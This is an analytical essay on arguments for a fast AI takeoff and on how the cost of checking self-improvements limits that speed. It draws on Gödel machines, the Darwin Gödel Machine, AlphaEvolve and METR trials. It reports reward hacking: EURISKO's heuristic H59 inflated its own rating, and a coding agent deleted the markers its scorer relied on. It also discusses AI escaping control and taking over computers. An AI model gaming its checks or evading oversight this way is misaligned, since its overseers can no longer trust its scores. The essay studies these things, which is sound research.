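Yudkowsky begins his argument for speed by comparing two investors who each own a bond that pays $10 a year. One spends the interest, so the total received grows in a straight line. The other uses it to buy more bonds, so the total grows exponentially. Reinvesting changes *y* = *mt* to d*y*/d*t* = *my*. Until now, he argues, intelligence has been like the bond whose owner spends the interest. Natural selection, working at a constant strength, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Brains of roughly constant quality then built up knowledge and technology at an exponential pace or a little faster. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would use the knowledge it builds up to improve the intelligence that produces it.

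He does not conclude that the result must be fast. A loop of this kind may also peter out, and he gives a nice example. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Suppose it can make itself 20% faster, and that the faster version gets 20% more optimizing done in the same time. Its next version will be 24% faster than the original, the one after that 24.8%, and the series never gets past 25%. (He says much the same of EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that could rewrite its own rules and eventually ran out of useful changes.)

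The compiler is also about as easy to check as a self-improving program can be. The new version should produce the same output as the old, so one can run both and compare. Easy checking therefore isn't enough for an explosion. The check is easy because the compiler can change only its speed, whereas a system that is to become more intelligent has to produce outputs that the old version could not.

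Yudkowsky sees only an "extremely narrow soft takeoff keyhole" between petering out and FOOM. Progress would continue at a pace people found comfortable only if the law of diminishing returns were exactly right, and he thinks the historical record almost rules this out.

A commenter on one of the posts complained that this was a false dichotomy, since *m* in the equation can take any value and no value marks the border between fast and slow. Yudkowsky himself doubted that anyone could solve such equations for a real AI. Another reader asked why he didn't then admit that he had no idea what would happen. He answered that predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. The reply is fair, because one can know that a target is small without knowing the path of whatever might hit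 it.

But the width of the keyhole depends on how long a generation takes. Suppose each improvement leads to *k* further improvements one generation later, and call the pace comfortable if the rate of improvement takes between one and twenty years to double. If a generation lasts an hour, *k* must lie between 1.000004 and 1.00008, a range so narrow that an AI whose *k* was rising would pass through it almost at once. If a generation lasts three months, because each improvement needs a long training run before anyone knows whether it worked, *k* can lie anywhere between 1.009 and 1.19, a range more than two thousand times as wide.

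Long generations also slow growth when *k* is above 1. With three-month generations and a *k* of 2, the rate of improvement doubles every three months, which would be extraordinary but would leave people some time to notice. For the rate to double every week with generations of the same length, each improvement would have to set off about 8,000 others. So the dichotomy between flatline and FOOM holds if generations are short, which depends partly on how long checking takes. Yudkowsky's equations contain no generation time, since they treat growth as continuous.

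Another critic found the claim convincing only if the process had no negative feedback. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, and asked why the AI would not just "stomp on the mechanism". One example would be checking that gets harder as the system gets smarter. But his second question still matters, because an AI would have good reason to eliminate as much checking as it could, and insight is the obvious way to do that.

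### What insight saves

In the post of 1 December, Yudkowsky breaks down an AI's rate of progress into the quality of the opportunities near it, the resources it has for exploring them, and how efficiently it uses those resources. His list of resources includes computing power, sensory bandwidth and "trials". His scheme therefore includes the validation cost, because failed attempts use up trials. Insight makes the AI more efficient, so it gets more from each trial.

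Trials are mostly absent from the rest of the argument. The next day, Yudkowsky discussed a sudden gain in resources, by which he meant computing power. He imagined an AI that calculates it would need fifty years to engineer, implement and refine the changes it already has in mind, so it takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or legally rents a large number of computers. He allowed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI only ten times as fast, which would cut the fifty years to five. But he added that every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware, making each improvement more likely to lead to others. Extra computers would do less to shorten a test that has to run from beginning to end.

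Yudkowsky came closest to addressing checking directly in an exchange with readers. One reader argued that nobody can replace parts of a complicated running program and expect it to work. The reader expected a slow takeoff because an AI operating on its own brain would work slowly and painstakingly, and would leave "far more dead AIs than live ones". Others replied that telephone switches and network routers get new software while they are running. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that, unlike evolution, an AI with insight into its own algorithms does not make changes by random testing. He said an AI built to be safe would use deterministic abstract reasoning. He conceded that a badly written AI might be the kind of mess the first reader described, and that without insight it would probably get nowhere.

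This answer deals with random testing, which few engineers practise. A competent engineer reasons about the possible changes, makes the one that looks best, and then tests it. Yudkowsky compares a designer who tests at random with one who reasons and doesn't need to test, but leaves out the designer who reasons and then tests. His remark about deterministic reasoning suggests that he had proof in mind, at least for changes that might alter the AI's goals. But he offered no argument that the AI could prove a new design to be more intelligent.

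Insight reduces the number of candidates a designer has to consider. Yudkowsky's example is the chess match between IBM's Deep Blue and the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue searched the tree of possible moves, while Kasparov searched what Yudkowsky calls the compressed regularities of chess, and so considered far fewer positions. But if the designer still tests each candidate it chooses, an improvement can't take less time than one check. Suppose each check takes three months and checks run one at a time. A designer with one good proposal in ten needs ten checks on average, or 30 months, for each improvement it accepts. Insight that makes nine proposals in ten good cuts this to 3.3 months, and perfect insight cuts it to three. Once most proposals are good, further insight saves little time unless it also shortens the check or makes it safe to skip.

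It might do both. A designer who knows why a change works also knows where it could fail, and can test just that. An insight has to be tested only once and can then be used in every design it covers, just as nobody revalidates calculus for each new bridge. And a designer that is nearly always right may do better to skip slow checks, as the figures for unchecked changes showed. This is probably the strongest support for Yudkowsky's position. But the designer would need good reason to believe that it was nearly always right, and insights provide only limited help with that. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky concedes that insights don't quite cycle, because nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. Each new insight is therefore untested, and confidence in the old ones doesn't automatically extend to it.

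Fermi understood his pile very well, but by Yudkowsky's own account he still spent most of a working day checking it. He began withdrawing the last control rod at 10:37 a.m. and ordered the decisive pull at 3:25 p.m., after a false alarm and a break for lunch. Because of his theory, he didn't need to build dozens of piles to see which would work, but he still had to check the one he built. Checking took little work compared with building the pile, so the story supports Yudkowsky on how much checking is needed and counts against him only if he thought insight could eliminate it.

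### Better by what measure?

Another reader, a professional programmer, asked what "better" meant in the example of the memory algorithm. A new algorithm might store memories well but retrieve them badly, or give better answers more slowly. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would have something like an internal economy, with expected utility as its currency. If it spent computing time on its memory, it would have beliefs about what remembering is good for, which other tasks it serves, and how much those tasks are worth.

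This solves half of the problem, because the AI would know what to measure and could weigh a loss in one place against a gain in another. That is more than Good could offer when he looked for a criterion in 1959. But the AI would still have to do the measuring. Whether a new memory algorithm helps with planning depends on how two complicated parts of the system work together, and the AI's beliefs about that are forecasts. They may be very good, but the AI learns how good by comparing them with results.

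Yudkowsky expected the most important insights to come when the AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. He wrote that it would have to be able to rewrite the standard textbook on AI as well as its own source code. Until then, human programmers would push it along, and its own contributions would fade out if the programmers stopped. One commenter pointed out that this could give years or decades of warning. An AI at that point would start its takeoff understanding AI about as well as the researchers who built it, and human researchers still run a great many experiments. Its understanding could soon become far better, but the first generations of an intelligence explosion would have to come before then, when insight would do the least to reduce trial and error.

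### Proteins in seventy-two hours

Yudkowsky does not suppose that an AI could do everything by thought. FOOM in his sense probably includes molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), and the AI needs a way to start making these machines. He suggests that it could order custom proteins over the internet from laboratories that deliver in 72 hours.

The 72 hours are almost the only waiting time in Yudkowsky's account with a number attached, and they fit "weeks" much better than "hours". If each order depends on the results of the one before, an AI can place seven in three weeks. It can put many designs into each order, which helps if it knows in advance which alternatives are worth trying. In his 2013 paper, the AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, sends off its designs, and uses the proteins that come back to build better molecular factories. No order fails in this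 scenario, but it is only a sketch, and he warns that such concrete scenarios bring in many auxiliary assumptions. Still, if one design in ten worked and the AI had to try them in turn, finding one that worked would take a month, and somebody would also have to test each protein.

Some readers in 2008 found this the least believable part. One doubted that anyone could improve molecular simulation enough to make such designs possible on available hardware. Another complained that Yudkowsky seemed to expect the AI to sit in a cellar and think until it had a theory of everything. This reader objected that the AI would have to test its hypotheses, and cited the Large Hadron Collider as an example of what a test can involve. A defender answered that Yudkowsky expected an AI to need observations, but far fewer than people assume.

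Yudkowsky addresses this question only briefly. He lists humans' inefficient use of existing experimental data among the things that might speed up a takeoff. A better mind could presumably learn a good deal from old data. That would greatly reduce the need for new experiments in physics or biology, where the particles and proteins haven't changed since they were measured. It would help less in designing a new mind, because nobody has yet recorded how that mind behaves.

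### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky restated the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can invest its mental work in bigger or faster computers or in better algorithms, which then produce more mental work. The result depends on how much more they produce. He sketches three outcomes, each with its own range of *k*.

In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is less than 1. The argument for this scenario is that a linear gain in performance usually takes an exponential increase in computing, so *w* units of work return only log(*w*). Reinvesting the return then hardly helps, since a million units of work would return about 14, and adding those 14 to the million would raise the next return by only about 0.00001 units. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and growth speeds up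 gradually as AI takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", "prompt" *k* is much greater than 1.

His main evidence against the fizzle comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though one might expect it to if each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last. In 2008 he had also written that a human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and does not seem to need a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's. A reader objected that we would see a rapid rise in our past in any case, because only creatures that had become this intelligent could ask the question. Another replied that such a bias should have sped up our whole evolutionary history, not just the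 last stretch.

This evidence already includes the time needed for validation. In evolution, a change is tested when an animal grows up with it and either breeds or doesn't, and no method of checking is slower. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, or roughly 250,000 generations of twenty years each. If checking a better brain had become drastically harder as brains improved, growth should have slowed down. Apparently it did not, which is some evidence that β was not large over this range. It is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody has to design or grade the test of survival, and the test stays hard for cleverer animals because their rivals are getting cleverer too. The evidence also does not support a timescale of weeks, which has to be justified entirely by the difference between evolution and a designer with insight.

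We can learn even less about checking from chess, which the 2013 paper also counts as relevant evidence. A reader had observed in 2008 that people seem to gain chess rank in proportion to the time they study, whereas programs need exponentially more computing for the same gain. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of how much it helps to understand the regularities of a problem. But chess has exact rules and a clear result, so judging the outcome of a game takes almost no effort, and a program can play thousands of games to find out whether a change has made it stronger. The difference between human players and programs is in how they find good moves.

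Where, then, does the 2013 paper count verification? Its section headings cover the returns on brain size, speed, population and evolutionary pressure, the efficiency of civilization, one-time gains and even unknown unknowns, and none of them names testing or verification. This need not be an omission. A return is what remains after costs, so *k* would already be lower if the AI spent most of its work on tests that failed. Yudkowsky also stresses that an AI would act like a sensible investor. A pile of uranium doesn't push the control rod back out, but a rational agency looks for a way round an obstacle, and one that found some improvements slow to check would presumably start with others. (Sensible investors also pay to find out what they are buying.)

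The delay is harder to fit into *k*, so Yudkowsky uses the word "prompt" to account for it. Without its late neutrons, Fermi's pile had a *k* of 0.9946, so those neutrons limited how fast the reaction could grow. By analogy, Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains on short timescales, for example by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. He therefore counted the time it takes to manufacture hardware but treated software as prompt.

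A software improvement is prompt only if the AI can soon tell whether it helps. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 others that take an hour to make and check, and 0.3 that need three months of training before they can be checked. Together they give a *k* of 1.2, so growth continues. But because each improvement leads to fewer than one quick one, the quick improvements come in bursts of about ten that die out within a few days, and then the AI has to wait for its slow results. Each burst leads to about three slow improvements, so progress triples every three months. If each improvement led to 1.1 quick ones instead of 0.9, the number of quick improvements would double about every seven hours, and the slow ones would hardly matter.

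FOOM in hours or weeks therefore depends on whether there are enough improvements that an AI can check quickly to sustain the process on their own. Better use of existing computers is probably quick to check. So is a faster program that gives the same answers, though the compiler example shows how soon such gains can run out. A new way of learning may well not be. The examples of evolution and chess don't show how the quick improvements compare with the slow ones, and Yudkowsky's argument about insight, even if correct, shows only that the share of quick ones should increase as the AI comes to understand more.

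### Ngo's criticism and the surprise of scaling

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more general objection with Yudkowsky, in a long written conversation that the two made public. Ngo thought the early writings had focused too much on the powerful abstraction of optimization applied to itself, and too little on how such abstractions become messier in the real world. In particular, he found it convincing that AI would make substantial progress before any takeoff driven by self-improvement.

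Yudkowsky agreed that events had surprised him, especially the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. But he did not accept that messiness was the reason. He answered that you learn very little from hearing that the world is messy unless you can predict in which direction the messiness will change the outcome. He compared his own mistake to that of a company that worries about serving a million users and then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to write its program. The company's ideas about serving a million users may have been sound, but something else happened first. In AI, people made progress by applying 10,000 specialized chips to a problem, which produced powerful capabilities without self-improvement.

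Ngo replied that the mess does push in a predictable direction, away from the abstraction. He also argued that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it tacitly assumes that nothing else will make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that people should learn to state such premises aloud. But he maintained that he had always used self-improvement to explain how AI would go far beyond the human level, not how it would reach that level. In his view, a sufficiently clever AI that escapes human control will still go FOOM.

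Checking meets Yudkowsky's demand somewhat better than messiness in general does. A model that requires each change to pass a check before the next one starts can only be slower than a model that leaves checking out, whatever the details. It may still be faster than accepting changes unchecked, if many of them are bad. So one can know the direction of the error without knowing its size. Ngo and Yudkowsky did not discuss this case. They disagreed mostly about what would happen before self-improvement took over, and the delay from checking applies just as much afterwards.

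In another discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out to be even further towards his end of the scale than he had argued against Hanson, since it took unpleasantly little architectural complexity to produce systems that generalize, and they improved quickly with more computing. But he could now imagine a system reaching interesting superhuman levels without recursive self-improvement. That made it more plausible to him that the world might spend a while with AI that was not yet superintelligent before any FOOM began.

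The same surprise affects the argument about insight, because in 2008 Yudkowsky pictured an AI that understood and rewrote its own source code. A reader objected at the time that a working AI's code would probably be short and already well optimized, and that the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients, which the AI might find as hard to understand as we find our own brains. Large neural networks are much closer to the reader's picture. Their designers can read every line of a changed training procedure but still have to train the network to find out what it learns.

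## Self-improving programs that must pay for the check

The machines described by Good, Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky are hypothetical, so people can disagree indefinitely about how much checking they would need. Other designs for self-improving programs include the check as an explicit step, and some of these programs have run long enough for people to measure the resources it uses.

### A machine that waits for a proof

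Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program does the machine's ordinary work, such as controlling a robot. Meanwhile a proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that the machine should switch to it. The proof has to end in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

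u(switch now) > u(keep the current program)

Here u is expected utility, for example the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime. When the searcher proves such a theorem, the machine runs the new program, which may replace all of the old one, including the searcher. If the machine kept its current program, it would continue searching, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite it might find later. The proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, as well as better than never changing.

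To construct such a proof, the machine needs axioms that describe how its hardware changes state, what its initial software is, what resources each computation and physical action uses, and how the environment may respond, even if only as a set of probabilities. The theorem also refers to a particular moment, so the machine has to confirm that it can still switch in time.

Schmidhuber's utility function accounts for the computation that the proof search uses, whereas the growth equations of Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not count checking separately. Verifying a finished proof takes very little computation, because the instructions for building proofs cannot add an invalid step. Finding the proof can take enormously longer. The initial searcher tries short programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the time equal to its prior probability P. If the right program needs f steps, the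 search takes roughly f/P steps. Suppose that program has twenty instructions, each from a set of ten, so that P is 10⁻²⁰, and that it needs a thousand steps. At a billion steps a second, the search would take about three million years.

Schmidhuber meant this searcher only as a starting point, since the machine can replace it with a faster one. But the slow searcher first has to find the proof that justifies the replacement. He ends by asking which useful theorems a practical machine should have from the start, so that it doesn't have to prove them itself.

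Some proofs would be easy. Doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install the change, and the machine can prove this without calculating the exact utility of making the change or of not making it. Running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does, so even this machine could do some testing, by observing part of its own state and adding the observation to a proof.

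Most interesting changes are harder to prove useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool for a program that uses a language model to write software. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the program in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive what a large neural network will do with a new tool. Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. A machine that requires a proof it cannot find will avoid bad changes, but it will not improve. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a feasible Gödel machine remained out of reach until powerful language-model agents arrived, and that later designs such as Zhang's relaxed the requirement of proof.

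### How a rule in EURISKO raised its own rating

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, judged changes by their results. It grew out of an earlier program, AM, which explored mathematics with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that some of AM's heuristics suggested experiments and hypotheses, while others judged how useful or interesting the discoveries were. AM seemed to be limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. EURISKO could change its heuristics as well as its other concepts.

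Each concept in EURISKO had a numerical Worth, up to a maximum of 1000. The journalist George Johnson gives an example from Lenat's use of the program on Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The energy gun started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that armour against it was easy to provide. Concepts also had a slot for their creator's name. At first this was always Lenat, but the names of heuristics gradually replaced his as the program invented concepts of its own. Tasks also had ratings and credits. In the log of a March 1981 run, recorded in Lenat (1981), a task to look for examples of perfect squares has a rating of 825 and a note crediting heuristic H7.

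EURISKO raised the Worth of heuristics that led to valuable discoveries. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999 by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. Lenat could not at first see why H59 scored so well.

Counting the valuable discoveries credited to a heuristic is a reasonable check as long as heuristics cannot edit the credits. H59 could edit them, so its rating measured only how often it had done so. A heuristic's rating, called its Worth, also influenced what EURISKO did next, so a useless heuristic with a top rating would have taken time away from useful ones.

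Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics could modify any safeguard he wrote into the program. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. This protects the check, but it also keeps the program from improving it. A fixed check may work for a long time if the system changes slowly, but in an intelligence explosion somebody would have to keep replacing the protected code with a better test.

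In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky used EURISKO for a different purpose. He needed to explain why a program that could improve its own heuristics had not gone FOOM. He argued that its improvements did not set off enough further improvements, and he thought it lacked insight. He may be right, but the story of H59 suggests that such a program can also stall because it misjudges which of its changes were good. We are unlikely to find out how much each problem contributed. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a forum post, complains that Lenat never released the source code and that, as far as its writer knew, nobody had confirmed his results.

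### Near-certainty about goals

In the same year, Yudkowsky published a chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that sets a far higher standard for the check. He wanted an AI whose goals could be known to stay stable through many self-modifications. His model was chip design, in which engineers and software together can prove that a circuit with many millions of transistors works as intended. An AI might combine inventiveness and reliable verification in the same way when it changes its own code.

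The reliability has to be extremely high because errors accumulate, as in Liang's series of a hundred steps. If nothing repairs the goals afterwards, the risk per change can be no more than about one in a hundred million for them to have a 99% chance of surviving a million changes. Tests could hardly establish a rate that low, since being reasonably confident of it would take about 300 million trials without a failure. Proof is therefore attractive for checking goals, even though it is so hard to use for checking competence.

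In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff then identified a problem with proof itself. Suppose an AI accepts a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor is smarter, so the AI cannot list the successor's actions in advance. It knows only that the successor will prove each action safe before taking it, using the same axioms that the AI uses. The AI therefore needs a general principle that any action these axioms prove safe is in fact safe.

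A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. For a given statement P, a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. So the AI can trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only where it could have proved this without the successor, which means a cleverer successor is not much use.

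The AI could instead give its successor a weaker set of axioms, which its own stronger set can show to be reliable. But each successor would have to do the same, and after enough generations the axioms might be too weak to support much reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical devices can avoid the obstacle, though they thought these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. They left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it has only probabilities. The difficulty is logical, so faster computers would not remove it.

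Yudkowsky expected a takeoff in weeks or hours, yet he wanted each of a great many changes to pass a nearly perfect check of the program's goals. He did not lengthen his forecast to allow for these checks. A machine that thinks very fast might finish the proofs for them quickly, but he did not estimate how quickly.

A good reply is that Yudkowsky wanted builders to insist on the goal check, whereas the forecast was about what an AI might do whether or not they insisted. A system indifferent to the stability of its goals would skip the check and lose no time. A commenter on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* draws this distinction, saying that a friendly AI needs precise self-modification, which requires a precise theory of intelligence, while EURISKO's way is to throw together whatever works until the program is smart enough to FOOM.

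So the work of checking goals does not rule out a fast takeoff. It makes one more worrying, because a project that skipped the check would move faster than one that did it. But a system indifferent to its successor's goals would still have to do just as much work to check whether its changes had made it a better designer. Indifference may also be less common than the reply requires, because a system with a goal has a reason to make sure its successor shares it.

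### Tests in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues accepts evidence from tests where Schmidhuber's machine needed a proof. It improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model tools and instructions for writing software. The model stays the same and only the surrounding program changes. Each iteration has four steps:

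1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of test tasks, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code.

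The main test was SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. Each new agent tried ten tasks, and those that showed they could edit code tried fifty more. An agent that solved over 40% of the sixty and was one of the two best so far went on to another 140. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

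The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. With two iterations running at a time, each took roughly eight hours. Zhang and colleagues do not report separate costs for changing agents and testing them, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. A test on sixty tasks cost about $350, and 51% of the new agents could still edit code, so about 41 of the 80 took the full sixty-task test. Those tests would have cost about $14,000, or nearly two-thirds of the total. Including the short trials of failed agents and the longer tests of the best ones could bring testing's share to three-quarters or more.

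Some of that money also paid for design, since the record of a failed task helped identify the next improvement. Checking can also be much cheaper. Running a smaller model on sixty Polyglot tasks, which are simpler, cost $5. But a more capable agent needs harder tasks to show what it can do, so checking will tend to cost more as agents improve.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that accepted changes almost unchecked, always building on the newest agent that could still edit code. It reached only 23% on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot. Too strict a check also hurt performance. A version that always built on the best-scoring agent so far reached 39.7%. In the full system, the best agent's lineage dropped in score twice, at iterations 4 and 56, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have cut it off.

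This is good evidence that selection matters, but weaker evidence for recursion. When the original agent, rather than its improved successors, designed every change, the score still rose to 39% for about $10,000. The full run with self-improvement scored eleven points higher but cost more than twice as much. Gains with the fixed designer tapered off early, so spending more on it might not have closed the gap. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full run only on Polyglot, where three runs gave similar results.

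A generation took only eight hours because nobody retrained the language model. Instead, the agents gained better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. Zhang and colleagues left retraining to future work because it takes so much computation. If each generation had included a three-month training run, forty generations would have taken ten years.

### A perfect score without a solution

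The trouble with H59 recurred in another experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Their language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result, including tests that had supposedly passed, without running anything. They used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put a marker in the record. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted this as imitating a tool.

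One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as removing the invented results. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Its new code no longer wrote the markers that the scoring program looked for, even though the instructions had said to leave them alone.

Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the scoring functions from the agents, because such tricks were more frequent when the agents could see the functions. This was much like Lenat's protected code, but it was not enough, because the agent's own code produced the evidence that the scoring program used. Protecting a check properly also requires protecting the evidence, which becomes difficult when the system under test records most of it. The researchers discovered the trick by inspecting the agent's changes. Such inspection is also part of the work of validation, but it does not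 appear in a computing bill.

### Automatic evaluators

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves programs by a similar cycle. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two parts, a generator and an evaluator. The generator is a language model that alters some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores the results. The system can therefore work only on problems where someone can write a program that recognises a good answer.

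This still leaves room for some self-improvement. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A faster way to multiply matrices is as easy to check as the self-improving compiler, and it provides as little evidence about changes meant to produce better answers.

Running an evaluator may take seconds, but deciding what it should reward can take far longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. They could not write these down at the start because some requirements became clear only when they saw what the system produced. A cleverer system might take over this work,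 but it would then need some way to tell whether it had chosen a good test for itself.

### Getting more from each test

Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine are designed to make better use of their tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own. This comes closer to measuring how good the agent is as a designer, which is what matters in recursive self-improvement. But the results arrive later, much as Chalmers's superteacher has to wait for pupils to have pupils of their own.

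*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has the highest scores among the successors. It compares the records of earlier tests to work out which inherited changes helped, so it gets new ideas without running extra test tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) gives its results as 78.3% on sixty SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. It used a newer language model, so one cannot credit the whole difference from Zhang's 50% to better self-improvement.

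*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) returns to EURISKO's arrangement of letting the system change its evaluators. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that on Polyglot a reviewer agent gives a signal about each task before the full test and evolves together with the coding agent. Unlike in EURISKO, a new evaluator takes over only after a comparison with correct answers that do not depend on any evaluator. H59 would probably have failed such a comparison. But somebody has to supply the correct answers, and they become harder to obtain as the tasks get harder.

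Darzi and colleagues come closest to testing Yudkowsky's idea that insight can replace trial and error. They tried to predict from the text of a proposed change whether it would help, so that the system would have to test only the most promising of every eight proposals. They used a simple formula based on the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarise the change. To fit the formula, they first had to test 96 sample changes. On Polyglot, fitting used about 83% of each run's budget of 9,280 attempts at test tasks, which left enough to test 24 new agents. The Huxley-Gödel method, which needs no fitting, could test 144 on the same budget.

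The two methods performed about equally well. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model, the original agent solved 57.4% of the Polyglot tasks held back for the final comparison, the predictor's final agent solved 65.2%, and the Huxley-Gödel method's solved 64.0%. With the older GPT-4o on another benchmark, HumanEval+, the predictor led by 1.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from 0.9 points behind to 4.7 ahead.

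So even poor predictions made up for testing only one-sixth as many agents. Their rank correlation with the measured results was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. A model that could interpret the changes could presumably do much better than a formula with nine inputs. But the formula had to be fitted to test results, which took most of the budget, and Darzi and colleagues then left it unchanged for all 24 rounds. A system that changed a great deal from one generation to the next might have to refit it each time.

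## What checking costs in AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors check their own changes with automatic tests. In companies and universities, people still decide which changes to keep and which results to believe, but AI produces more and more of the work they judge. Most of the evidence on how this affects checking comes from software development, where records show who wrote each change, who reviewed it and how long the review took.

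### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

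Checking took up part of the extra time. Screen recordings showed the developers spending about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written. For a task that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes, a little over half of the slowdown. The 9% leaves out much of the time spent on failed attempts. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so each one they kept took at least 2.3 attempts on average, and they had to write prompts for the rejected ones too. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting all the changes and writing the code by hand.

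The developers also misjudged the tool. They expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the study they believed it had shortened them by 20%, when it had actually lengthened them. Watching a system at work is one way to check an upgrade, but here it misled people, and a company that chose its tools by asking its staff could have adopted one that slowed them down. Measuring the slowdown took about 490 hours of developers' time at $150 an hour, or roughly $74,000, and the confidence interval still ran from 2% to 39% longer.

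Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, since the projects were large and mature and the tools dated from early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

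METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Other developers declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. So as the tools improved, their improvement became harder to measure. A program that compares itself with a saved copy avoids this difficulty, because the old version can still be run on the same tasks. METR did not report what share of their time these developers spent on review, so the second trial doesn't show whether it had fallen.

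### More code than people can review

Both trials measured individuals. In an organisation, one person usually writes a change and another has to approve it, so AI can speed up the writer and leave the reviewer with a longer queue.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double its engineers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which somebody normally reviews before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 2.1 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers attribute an increase of only about 1.5 times to AI, because part of the rise may reflect changes across the whole company. The total number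 of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

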